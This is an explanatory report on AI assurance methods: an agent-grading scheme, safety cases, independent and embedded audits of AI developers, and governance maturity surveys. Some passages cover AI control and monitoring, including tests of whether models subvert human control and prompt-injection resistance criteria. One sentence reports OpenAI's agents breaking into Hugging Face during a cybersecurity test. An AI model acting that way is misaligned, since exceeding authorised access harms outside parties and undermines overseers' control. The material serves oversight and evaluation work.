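Most maturity models grade an organisation, but *AgentStripes*, from the Indian company Algen.AI, grades a single released version of an agent, from 0 to 7 "stripes". Assessors rate 40 capabilities from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), such as whether a run can continue without limit and whether actions with real effects wait for a person's approval. They record the strength of the evidence separately, so that a safeguard the developer has only described doesn't count the same as one somebody has seen working.

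| Where the evidence comes from | Credit | Highest level possible if a safety behaviour has only this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 | 2 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 | 2 |
| The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 | 4 |
| A published test suite that anyone can run again | 0.95 | 6 |
| The assessor's own test environment | 1.00 | 6 |
| Tests independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 | 7 |

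Each capability's score is its rating divided by three, multiplied by the credit for its evidence. The assessors average these scores, giving more weight to capabilities whose failure would do more harm, and express the average out of 100. Every 12.5 points adds a stripe. Limits called gates cap the final level. They depend on basic documentation, the main safeguards, and whether anyone has demonstrated those safeguards in actual runs.

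The gates matter because the score alone can give odd results. A strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation earns 0.50, slightly more than the 0.47 for an adequate safeguard in the code. But documentation alone cannot get an agent past level two. Naik and colleagues explain why with the example of an approval step that is in the code but that a setting turns off in production, a problem that running the agent would reveal but reading the code would not.

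They tried the model on 30 public agent projects written in Python. Three AI judges, all Claude models, read a selection of each project's code and documents, and fixed rules turned their ratings into levels. Nobody ran the agents, and without evidence from runs, no project could exceed level two. Seventeen projects reached level one and one reached level two. The other 12 were undecided, nine between levels zero and one and three between levels one and two.

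The undecided results are little evidence about the agents, because in every undecided project the judges lacked material that was in the release but not in the selection they saw, a median of 11 files per project. A new panel judging the same selections reached the same level in 27 of 30 cases, but a new panel judging different selections did so in only 11 of 22, which is no better than chance. An organisation that chooses which documents to show an assessor may therefore strongly influence the grade, even if every document is genuine.

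The levels are not yet validated. Nobody has shown that agents with more stripes fail less often, and Naik and colleagues have only proposed a study to find out. They set the thresholds by their own judgement and revised the rules after seeing results on these same 30 projects. A more lenient safety threshold would change 13 of the 30 levels. No human assessor checked the ratings. The researchers rule out using a level to accept an agent for deployment, to certify it or to predict incidents.

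Even at the upper levels, a deployer would still have plenty to do. To show that it resists instructions hidden in documents or web pages, an agent must pass at least twenty attack cases, each repeated at least five times, without a failure. By the logic of the rule of three, twenty clean cases are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14 per cent, and repeating an attack adds less information than trying a new one. The safeguards are also only a baseline for agents in general. Naik and colleagues say that judging a particular deployment needs a separate analysis of its hazards, which for the insurer would cover old houses near rivers.

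The study is best read as a test of a grading method. It supports recording what a safeguard does separately from the evidence for it, but it also gives reason not to trust the number the method produces.

### OpenAI adopts safety cases

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have promoted safety cases for the most capable AI models. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe, and they list open questions about how to construct them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

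OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The paper described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

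This endorsement is significant, but it comes from a developer and concerns that developer's own models and training. The insurer is in a similar position to the railway with a points controller. A developer's safety case could support part of the argument about the claims agent, for instance that the underlying model rarely follows instructions hidden in a customer's letter. The insurer would have to see that safety case and check that its own set-up meets the stated conditions, and it would still have to write the part about refusals itself.

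In one respect, a deployer's safety argument is easier to make than a developer's. OpenAI has to argue for the safety of a model that can do an enormous range of things, many of them unforeseen. The insurer can restrict its agent to home-insurance claims, give it only a few tools and cap its payments, and then argue only that the agent is safe within those limits.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

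The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and his *Nimrod Review* (2009) is the standard reference for what can go wrong with the method. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger of fuel escaping close to a very hot air duct and prevented the loss of the aircraft. But the people who wrote the actual safety case mostly assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for some thirty years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete.

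The assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway was itself a bad argument from clean trials. The RAF had added air-to-air refuelling in 1982, well after the aircraft entered service, and fuel that overflowed during refuelling most likely fed the fire. Many of the thirty years of flying therefore tested a different system in a different use. An insurer makes the same mistake if it cites two years without incidents from an agent that only recommended decisions as evidence that an agent that now makes them is safe.

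Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem extends beyond one bad document. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wants engineers to look for ways it could be unsafe instead. Her concern applies fully to the claims agent. If the insurer has already announced the launch date, the manager writing the safety case knows what it has to conclude and can keep adding evidence until it looks convincing.

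Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod safety case was badly done, and that Haddon-Cave wanted to reform the method, not abolish it. He proposed calling the documents "risk cases", keeping them short and easy to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment write them. Defenders can also point out that the structure made the failure visible, because the document listed the open hazards and any reader could have counted them. A general statement that the RAF took safety seriously would not have shown that any hazards were still open.

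The reply is partly right, but it depends on somebody reading the document sceptically. Writing doubts next to each claim helps, as does paying someone to attack the argument before the launch date is fixed. The bank regulators' idea of effective challenge is useful because it includes the power to get changes made, which a critic inside a project team often lacks. A critic described as independent may still fail to check the argument. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it signed off BAE Systems' work without reading the reports.

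## The case for independent auditors

Supporters of independent audit, who don't defend sign-offs like QinetiQ's, want an outsider who decides what to examine, has access to it, and can publish the result. They argue that without such a person, even a careful safety case can't convince anyone outside the organisation, because the owner alone chose the evidence.

### When the owner chooses the evidence

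Reporting only selected test results can mislead even when every test is done honestly. If 3 in every 100 of the claims agent's refusals are wrong, a random batch of 100 refusals will contain no errors only about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048). But if the insurer's handlers check twenty such batches and the board sees only the best one, there is about a 62 per cent chance that the board sees a batch with no errors (1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁰).

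This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. A manager may have set the other nineteen batches aside for reasons that seemed sound, such as a software update that week or a new handler. The board can't tell whether a spotless batch was the only one drawn or the best of twenty. An auditor can find out by demanding all twenty results or by drawing a fresh batch.

Managers also have reasons to prefer good news. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their tests, or to approve a model early so that it launches on time. Careful companies suffer too, because they pay for precautions while a careless rival makes the same claims more cheaply, and customers can't tell the two apart.

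The usual warning against self-certification comes from aviation, where the US regulator let Boeing do much of the work of certifying its own 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. In AI, government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outside testers find problems, though the developers might have found some of them on their own.

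### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long had to tell readers how thoroughly they checked, and they use two main levels of assurance. For limited assurance, an accountant mostly questions managers and checks whether the figures are plausible compared with each other and with last year's. The accountant then reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to change a reader's decision.

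Reasonable assurance is the level a full audit provides. The accountant tests the controls and the underlying records, asks outsiders such as banks to confirm balances, and then gives a positive opinion that the figures are fairly stated. This assurance is high but not absolute, and the accountant can still miss a well-planned fraud.

A firm giving limited assurance on the claims agent might interview the claims director, read the monthly sample results and ask about any sudden rise in refusals. It could then write that it had seen nothing to suggest that more than 1 in 100 refusals was wrongful. A firm giving reasonable assurance would sample several hundred refusals itself, have its own experts decide them again, and try to get a refusal to bypass the review step. It could then give its opinion that the rate of wrongful refusals was below 1 in 100.

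The two statements sound similar to a customer, but a firm that had hardly looked could truthfully make the first. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with this "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, though auditors never promised that.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers of an audit of an AI developer would know what the auditors could and couldn't have found.

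| Level | Typical length | Access | Reliance on company statements | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Heavy; auditors take most statements at face value | One system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | Auditors check samples directly, but assume the company isn't deceiving them | One or more systems, plus company practices |
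| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside all models; any process, decision or relevant member of staff | Auditors verify everything material | The whole company |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections of hardware | None that matters; auditors assume the company may cheat | The whole company, including hidden training runs |

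In the example conclusions, an AAL-1 auditor might use the accountant's double negative and report finding no evidence, in three weeks of tests, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. An AAL-2 auditor can therefore catch a company that shows only its best results, but probably not one that hides a whole model.

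Brundage and colleagues think that frontier AI in general needs at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading few developers should aim for AAL-2 soon. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, aren't feasible yet, for technical as well as financial reasons. At AAL-3, an auditor has to know that the company has disclosed all its large training runs, which requires reliable accounts of what all its computers were doing. Nobody has a good way to produce those. Auditors would also need secure environments that let them study a model's internals without being able to leak them, and so far researchers have tried the leading tool for this only on small systems that weren't in production. AAL-4 also requires hardware that can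 prove what it has run, and auditors who destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they called both dates uncertain.

At every level, a finding lapses when one of its stated conditions fails. An audit of the claims agent might hold only for the current model, the current instructions and a workload that is mostly burst pipes. If the supplier replaced the model, the finding about refusals would lapse immediately, even if the certificate ran until next year. The finding that the insurer has a competent claims director would still hold. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a deep look at governance once or twice a year, a review after each release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

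The levels are meant for developers, and an insurer doesn't need anyone to inspect its chips. But the insurer can still ask how much the auditor took on trust in any audit.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place to make independent audits of commercial algorithms compulsory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor check their automated hiring and promotion tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

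For the main calculation, the auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.70. US employment regulators have traditionally treated anything below 0.80, or four-fifths, as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 can still comply as long as it publishes the ratio.

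For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers as an applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, in each case from under 5 per cent of the employers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 44 reports covering 116 bias audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025), but found them for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

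These numbers can't be used to calculate a rate of lawbreaking, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer more or less decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no report may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may not use such a tool. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the investigators also suspected that employers published good results and held back bad ones. If they did, the published audits are skewed by the same selective disclosure that auditing was supposed to prevent. Employers may have a legal reason to hold back results, since a lawyer might well advise a client that ignoring the law is safer than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit.

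Enforcement didn't make up for this. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). His December 2025 audit criticised how the department handled complaints and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of his recommendations.

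Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective audit regime, partly because it left key terms unclear. That seems right, but the law failed mostly in deciding who needed an audit and in pursuing those who didn't publish one. This is much weaker evidence about whether a competent audit of a hiring tool is useful.

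### Auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike New York's audits, those at the leading AI developers are voluntary and involve only a handful of companies, but the auditors see far more.

Until recently, outside testers usually got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo points out that the problem arose long before the final version of the model, so tests of that version couldn't have caught it.

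METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, already had more access than most evaluators. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at AAL-1. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

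OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
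| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

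Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is open about the pilot's restrictions. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

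OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but considers the promise unmet. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, which is a fair description because Goodfire's main readers are the company's own researchers.

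### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

The best example so far of what an auditor adds concerns one phrase in a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

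"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of a figure of 1.97, but many readers would take it to mean well short of two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Outsiders could not have learned from the published text how close the figure was to two.

Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

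A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

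A UK House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The public therefore now has to trust METR, rather than Anthropic, about how fast Anthropic's research is going.

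### Who pays, and who controls access

Enron and Wirecard both paid auditors who missed enormous frauds. The same conflict of interest now exists in AI. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also want a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB and with government-approved standards, to hold auditors to account.

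An auditor that takes no payment from a company can still depend on it in other ways. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI still approves its staff and decides what it may see. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar point about METR, which has authority at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

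Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fails on the most important point, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove its examiners. Pooled funding would end the evaluators' financial dependence on Anthropic, but only a law or a binding contract can prevent the company from removing them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

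METR's work still has value. It published an unwelcome finding about the company that had given it access, which a captive auditor probably would not have done. The concern is what would happen after a third or fourth such finding.

### Scarce auditors, trade secrets and box-ticking

Few people can do these audits. METR is studying both Anthropic and OpenAI, so two of the leading developers depend partly on the same small organisation. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but experienced people take longer to find than money. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists in areas such as biology or security. However, rushed accreditation can lower standards. The rules for certifying companies to ISO/IEC 42001 already allow auditors with only one year of AI experience. For now, it makes sense to ration audits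 and use them where an error would hurt people most.

The need to protect trade secrets is a stronger objection to independent audits than the companies' critics tend to admit. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor with access to several developers' secrets would be an attractive target. Buyers and sellers of companies already handle a similar problem with "clean teams", who may study a rival's confidential papers but take no part in decisions that could exploit them. Such methods let an auditor see the evidence safely, but nobody else can see it. Auditors therefore need to tell readers how far their conclusions rest on redacted material, as METR did. A regulator or an independent second auditor with the same access could check more than readers can.

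Box-ticking was the easy way to comply with Local Law 144, and frontier audits could become box-ticking too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature. AI companies don't make standardised claims about losing control of their systems, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, so an auditor has little to audit against. She would rather the evidence were public, so that scientists could debate it. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and attack a system creatively, as security testers do, instead of following a checklist. That reduces the risk of relying on an outdated checklist, but it makes an audit depend even more on the auditor's judgement, which is what Cotra objects to.

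Her objection is much weaker for an ordinary deployer. An auditor of the claims agent can define a wrongful refusal, sample 300 refusals and count how many were wrongful. So the systems that now get the most attention from embedded auditors are, perhaps oddly, the hardest to audit well.

Companies also worry that outsiders will displace people who know the system better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says outside assessment complements a developer's internal work. Brundage and colleagues agree that auditing doesn't replace it. The insurer's own handlers, for example, can check refusals every week, while an auditor might come once a year. But this doesn't settle who chooses which parts the auditor checks. If the company chooses, it can steer the auditor towards its best work, and the board again sees only one batch out of twenty.

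### How to tell whether audits improve safety

The accountancy firm EY reports that assurance reviews find problems, but even an accurate audit may change nothing if nobody fixes those problems or the fixes don't work.

Pollution control offers unusually good evidence that audit design matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants had been choosing and paying their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came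 from the change in payment alone. The auditors also had a legal limit to test against, and a regulator could punish plants that exceeded it.

Nobody has run a trial like this for AI, but a regulator could. If it oversaw 60 insurers that use AI claims agents, it could randomly choose 30 to audit this year and audit the other 30 next year. Separate claims handlers would check 300 refusals at every insurer before the first audits and again a year later. If wrongful refusals fell clearly further at the audited insurers, the audits would be the likely reason. Counting the faults that auditors list wouldn't be enough, because a longer list may only mean that the auditor was stricter.

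There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment. A developer could instead plant faults in a test copy of its systems, such as a monitor that skips one kind of agent, and see how many the auditors find. Outsiders could also record what auditors approved and compare it with later incidents. If auditors missed most of the planted faults, or approved controls that later failed, their clean reports would be weak evidence of safety, even if the auditors were independent.

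## How surveys measure governance maturity, and what the scores show

Few boards can wait two years for a trial or pay auditors to hunt for planted faults. They usually get a maturity score instead, which is cheap because it comes from a questionnaire. Executives describe their own organisation's governance, a consultancy converts the answers into a number, and the insurer's board learns that the company scored 2.1 against an average of 2.3. Nobody tests an AI system. The score could still be useful evidence if organisations with higher scores had fewer failures, but that is hard to judge from the published surveys, partly because of how the scores are built.

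### From answers to levels

In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) complained that many questionnaires of this kind have unclear scoring, and published their own method in detail. The team, from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. A recruitment firm found the respondents, all top executives with some knowledge of their company's decisions on responsible AI. The team excluded companies with annual revenue below $499 million and looked for those that had identified specific AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years, so the sample leaned towards large companies that were already paying attention to these issues.

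Each company got two scores out of 100. The organisational score was the average across eight questions about areas such as risk management, purchasing and monitoring. Each question had ranked answers worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points.

The operational score concerned safeguards on the AI systems themselves, such as reducing bias or testing resistance to attack. Executives ticked the risks that were relevant to their company, then said how far it had put in place the safeguards listed for those risks. A fully operational safeguard earned 100 points and anything less earned nothing. The team averaged these points too, and converted both scores into levels:

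| Average score | Level |
|---|---|
| 0 to 12.5 | 1, initial |
| 12.5 to 37.5 | 2, assessing |
| 37.5 to 62.5 | 3, determined |
| 62.5 to 87.5 | 4, managed |
| 87.5 to 100 | 5, optimised |

Suppose the insurer's chief operating officer gives five organisational answers worth 75 points and three worth 50. The average is 65.6, which is level four. The officer also ticks two risks, and three of the ten safeguards listed for those risks are fully running. The score is 30 points, which is level two.

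Many real companies showed the same split. Most reached level four for organisation, and 9 per cent reached level five. For operations, the average score was about 35, and only 0.8 per cent reached level five. No company reached the top level for both. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies' policies are more advanced than their practice, and warn that organisations may look better prepared than they are.

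They are probably right, but their scoring rule exaggerates the gap because it gives half marks for a committee that is only partly in place and none for a safeguard in the same state. A company can reach the top organisational level by scoring 100 on four answers and 75 on four more, but to reach the top operational level it needs at least seven of every eight safeguards fully running.

Companies that ticked more risks tended to get lower operational scores, which the team attributes to the complexity of the work. But a company isn't scored on safeguards against a risk it overlooks. If the insurer's officer doesn't tick reliability, for example, the insurer loses no points for never having tested its refusals.

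### Two firms that average 2.6

Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. Here are two invented firms, rated from 1 to 4 on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 4 | 3 |
| Risk management | 4 | 3 |
| Data and technology | 3 | 3 |
| Governance | 1 | 2 |
| Controls on AI agents | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2.6** | **2.6** |
| **Minimum** | **1** | **2** |

If both firms let an agent settle insurance claims, Firm A is more worrying because it has an excellent strategy but almost nothing to stop the agent. The two firms have the same average score, but a rule that takes the lowest score would rank Firm A lower. The staged software model of 1991 worked more like that rule.

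Using the lowest score as the overall result also has faults. A firm with four 4s and one 1 gets the same result as a firm with all 1s, and one misread question can give a well-governed organisation a low result. The lowest score may also come from an area that hardly matters to the firm, such as controls on agents at a firm that has no agents.

Averages also treat the step from level one to level two as equal to the step from three to four, though the levels are only ranks. If level four were worth six points instead of four, Firm A would average 3.4 and Firm B would stay at 2.6. The questionnaire gives no basis for choosing between these spacings. A board should ask for all five scores and which systems the answers describe. If a company monitors 190 of its 200 AI systems, an executive may answer "yes, we monitor our AI" with only those 190 in mind.

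### McKinsey's rise from 2.0 to 2.3

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* uses these five dimensions and four levels. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were directly responsible for AI governance, risk management or investment decisions, or had expertise in them. The article gives no formula for turning their answers into scores.

The average score was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Only about 30 per cent of organisations reached level three or above in strategy, governance or controls on agents. Technology, media and telecoms companies and financial services scored highest among industries, and Asia–Pacific scored highest among regions. Organisations that spent at least $25 million on responsible AI scored well above the rest. Among respondents, 74 per cent called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72 per cent said the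 same of cybersecurity, but in nearly every category of risk, fewer were actively mitigating the risk than considered it relevant. Almost 60 per cent said gaps in knowledge and training were holding back responsible AI, up from about 50 per cent the year before.

The earlier edition, McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, drew on more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and had four dimensions, divided into 21 parts. McKinsey added the dimension on agents for 2026. This addition can't easily explain that year's rise in scores, because agent controls are among the weakest areas and would tend to pull an average down.

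A change in who answered could explain some of the increase. In the earlier edition, American companies averaged 2.4 and Indian ones 2.5, compared with 2.0 overall, so a sample with more of either would score higher even if no company had changed. Surveying the same companies in both years would have avoided this problem. The 2026 respondents were also people who work on AI governance or know it well, and they may be generous about their own work or unusually aware of its gaps. Some improvement seems likely, given how much attention the subject received in 2025, but its size is unknown.

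In McKinsey's most quoted comparison, organisations that gave someone clear responsibility for responsible AI, especially in a dedicated governance role or an audit or ethics team, averaged 2.6 on a four-level maturity scale. Those with no clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. That is a big difference, but as with training in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, part of the gap probably comes from how maturity is measured, because a maturity questionnaire gives credit for clear responsibilities. The insurer should still name an owner for its claims agent, but this comparison adds little support for doing so.

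### The policy and the bypass

In September 2026, EY released a survey of 202 senior AI executives at US public companies under a headline about an "AI governance gap" (EY, 2026). Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, describes the companies as valued above $1 billion, while EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* gives the threshold as $1 billion in annual revenue.

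Ninety-eight per cent of the organisations surveyed had a formal AI governance policy, but 26 per cent could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems, and 47 per cent admitted that someone had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. Of the 91 per cent that were piloting or using agents, about half had not updated their governance to cover them.

Nearly every company had a policy and nearly half had bypassed governance, so at least four in ten had both a policy and a known bypass. For large American companies, then, having a policy is almost no evidence that anybody follows it.

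The admissions deserve more trust than most survey answers, since an executive has little to gain from admitting to a bypass. The reported figures are also likely to be too low. The 47 per cent in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) are people who *know* that their organisation bypassed its processes, and some of the others presumably haven't heard about a bypass at theirs. The same goes for unauthorised agents, because a company with poor detection may not realise how poor it is.

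A different survey, reported by Dataconomy, suggests the same. Of 235 security chiefs and other senior security leaders at large enterprises, 92 per cent lacked full visibility of their "AI identities", roughly the accounts through which AI tools get into company systems. Three-quarters had discovered unauthorised AI tools running with credentials or high-level access that nobody was monitoring. Full visibility is a much harder test than being able to detect an unauthorised agent, so the 92 and 26 per cent figures don't contradict each other. Security chiefs may also know more about the gaps in their companies' oversight of AI.

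One of EY's results is better news for assurance. Among organisations that put AI deployments through formal assurance reviews, 92 per cent had found problems, and Neely adds that the reviews went on to change deployment decisions. The figure is a share of organisations rather than reviews, so a company that found one fault in fifty reviews would count towards it. Still, evidently few of these organisations had reviews that never found anything, which would be a reason to stop paying for them.

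### An audit that nobody sat

Grant Thornton, another accountancy and advisory firm, found that 78 per cent of business executives "lack strong confidence" that they could pass an independent audit of AI governance within 90 days. This finding opens its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* and is the survey figure most likely to reach the insurer's board. The firm surveyed 950 senior leaders in ten industries, including 100 in insurance, between 23 February and 18 March 2026.

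The 78 per cent covers everyone who did not choose "very confident", from executives who were fairly sure of passing to those who expected to fail badly. Later coverage overstated the finding. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* reported that nearly 8 in 10 executives say their company "couldn't pass". Recamara's *Widening 'AI proof gap' exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* gave the proper wording in the article, but the line under the headline said most firms were struggling to pass. Grant Thornton's own report also treated confidence in passing as likelihood of passing. Among companies that described their AI as fully integrated, 74 per cent were very confident, against 7 per cent of those still piloting it, and the report later describes the fully integrated companies as "10 times more likely to pass".

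The 950 leaders surveyed were guessing how their companies would do in an audit. No company was audited for the survey, and Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits* acknowledges that no widely accepted standard for such an audit exists. Each leader therefore had to imagine what the audit would involve, and those who imagined a stricter one may have been better informed.

The tenfold difference has a further weakness, common to nearly all these surveys, because the same person reported both how far the company had integrated AI and how confident they were about an audit. An optimistic executive will tend to give the more favourable answer to both questions, which alone creates a link between them. Claims of integration can also be unfounded, and Grant Thornton's own *Technology industry* report advises companies to demand proof when a team describes its AI as fully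 integrated.

Grant Thornton's analysis of boards is more careful and uses a rule close to the minimum rule. It counts a board's oversight as strong only if the board has had briefings on AI, set expectations for AI governance, and made AI risk part of its continuing oversight. Just over half of boards had done each of the last two, but only 11 per cent had done all three. Averaging the three would have given the same boards a much better score. Even among respondents whose boards had strong oversight, only 37 per cent were very confident about an audit.

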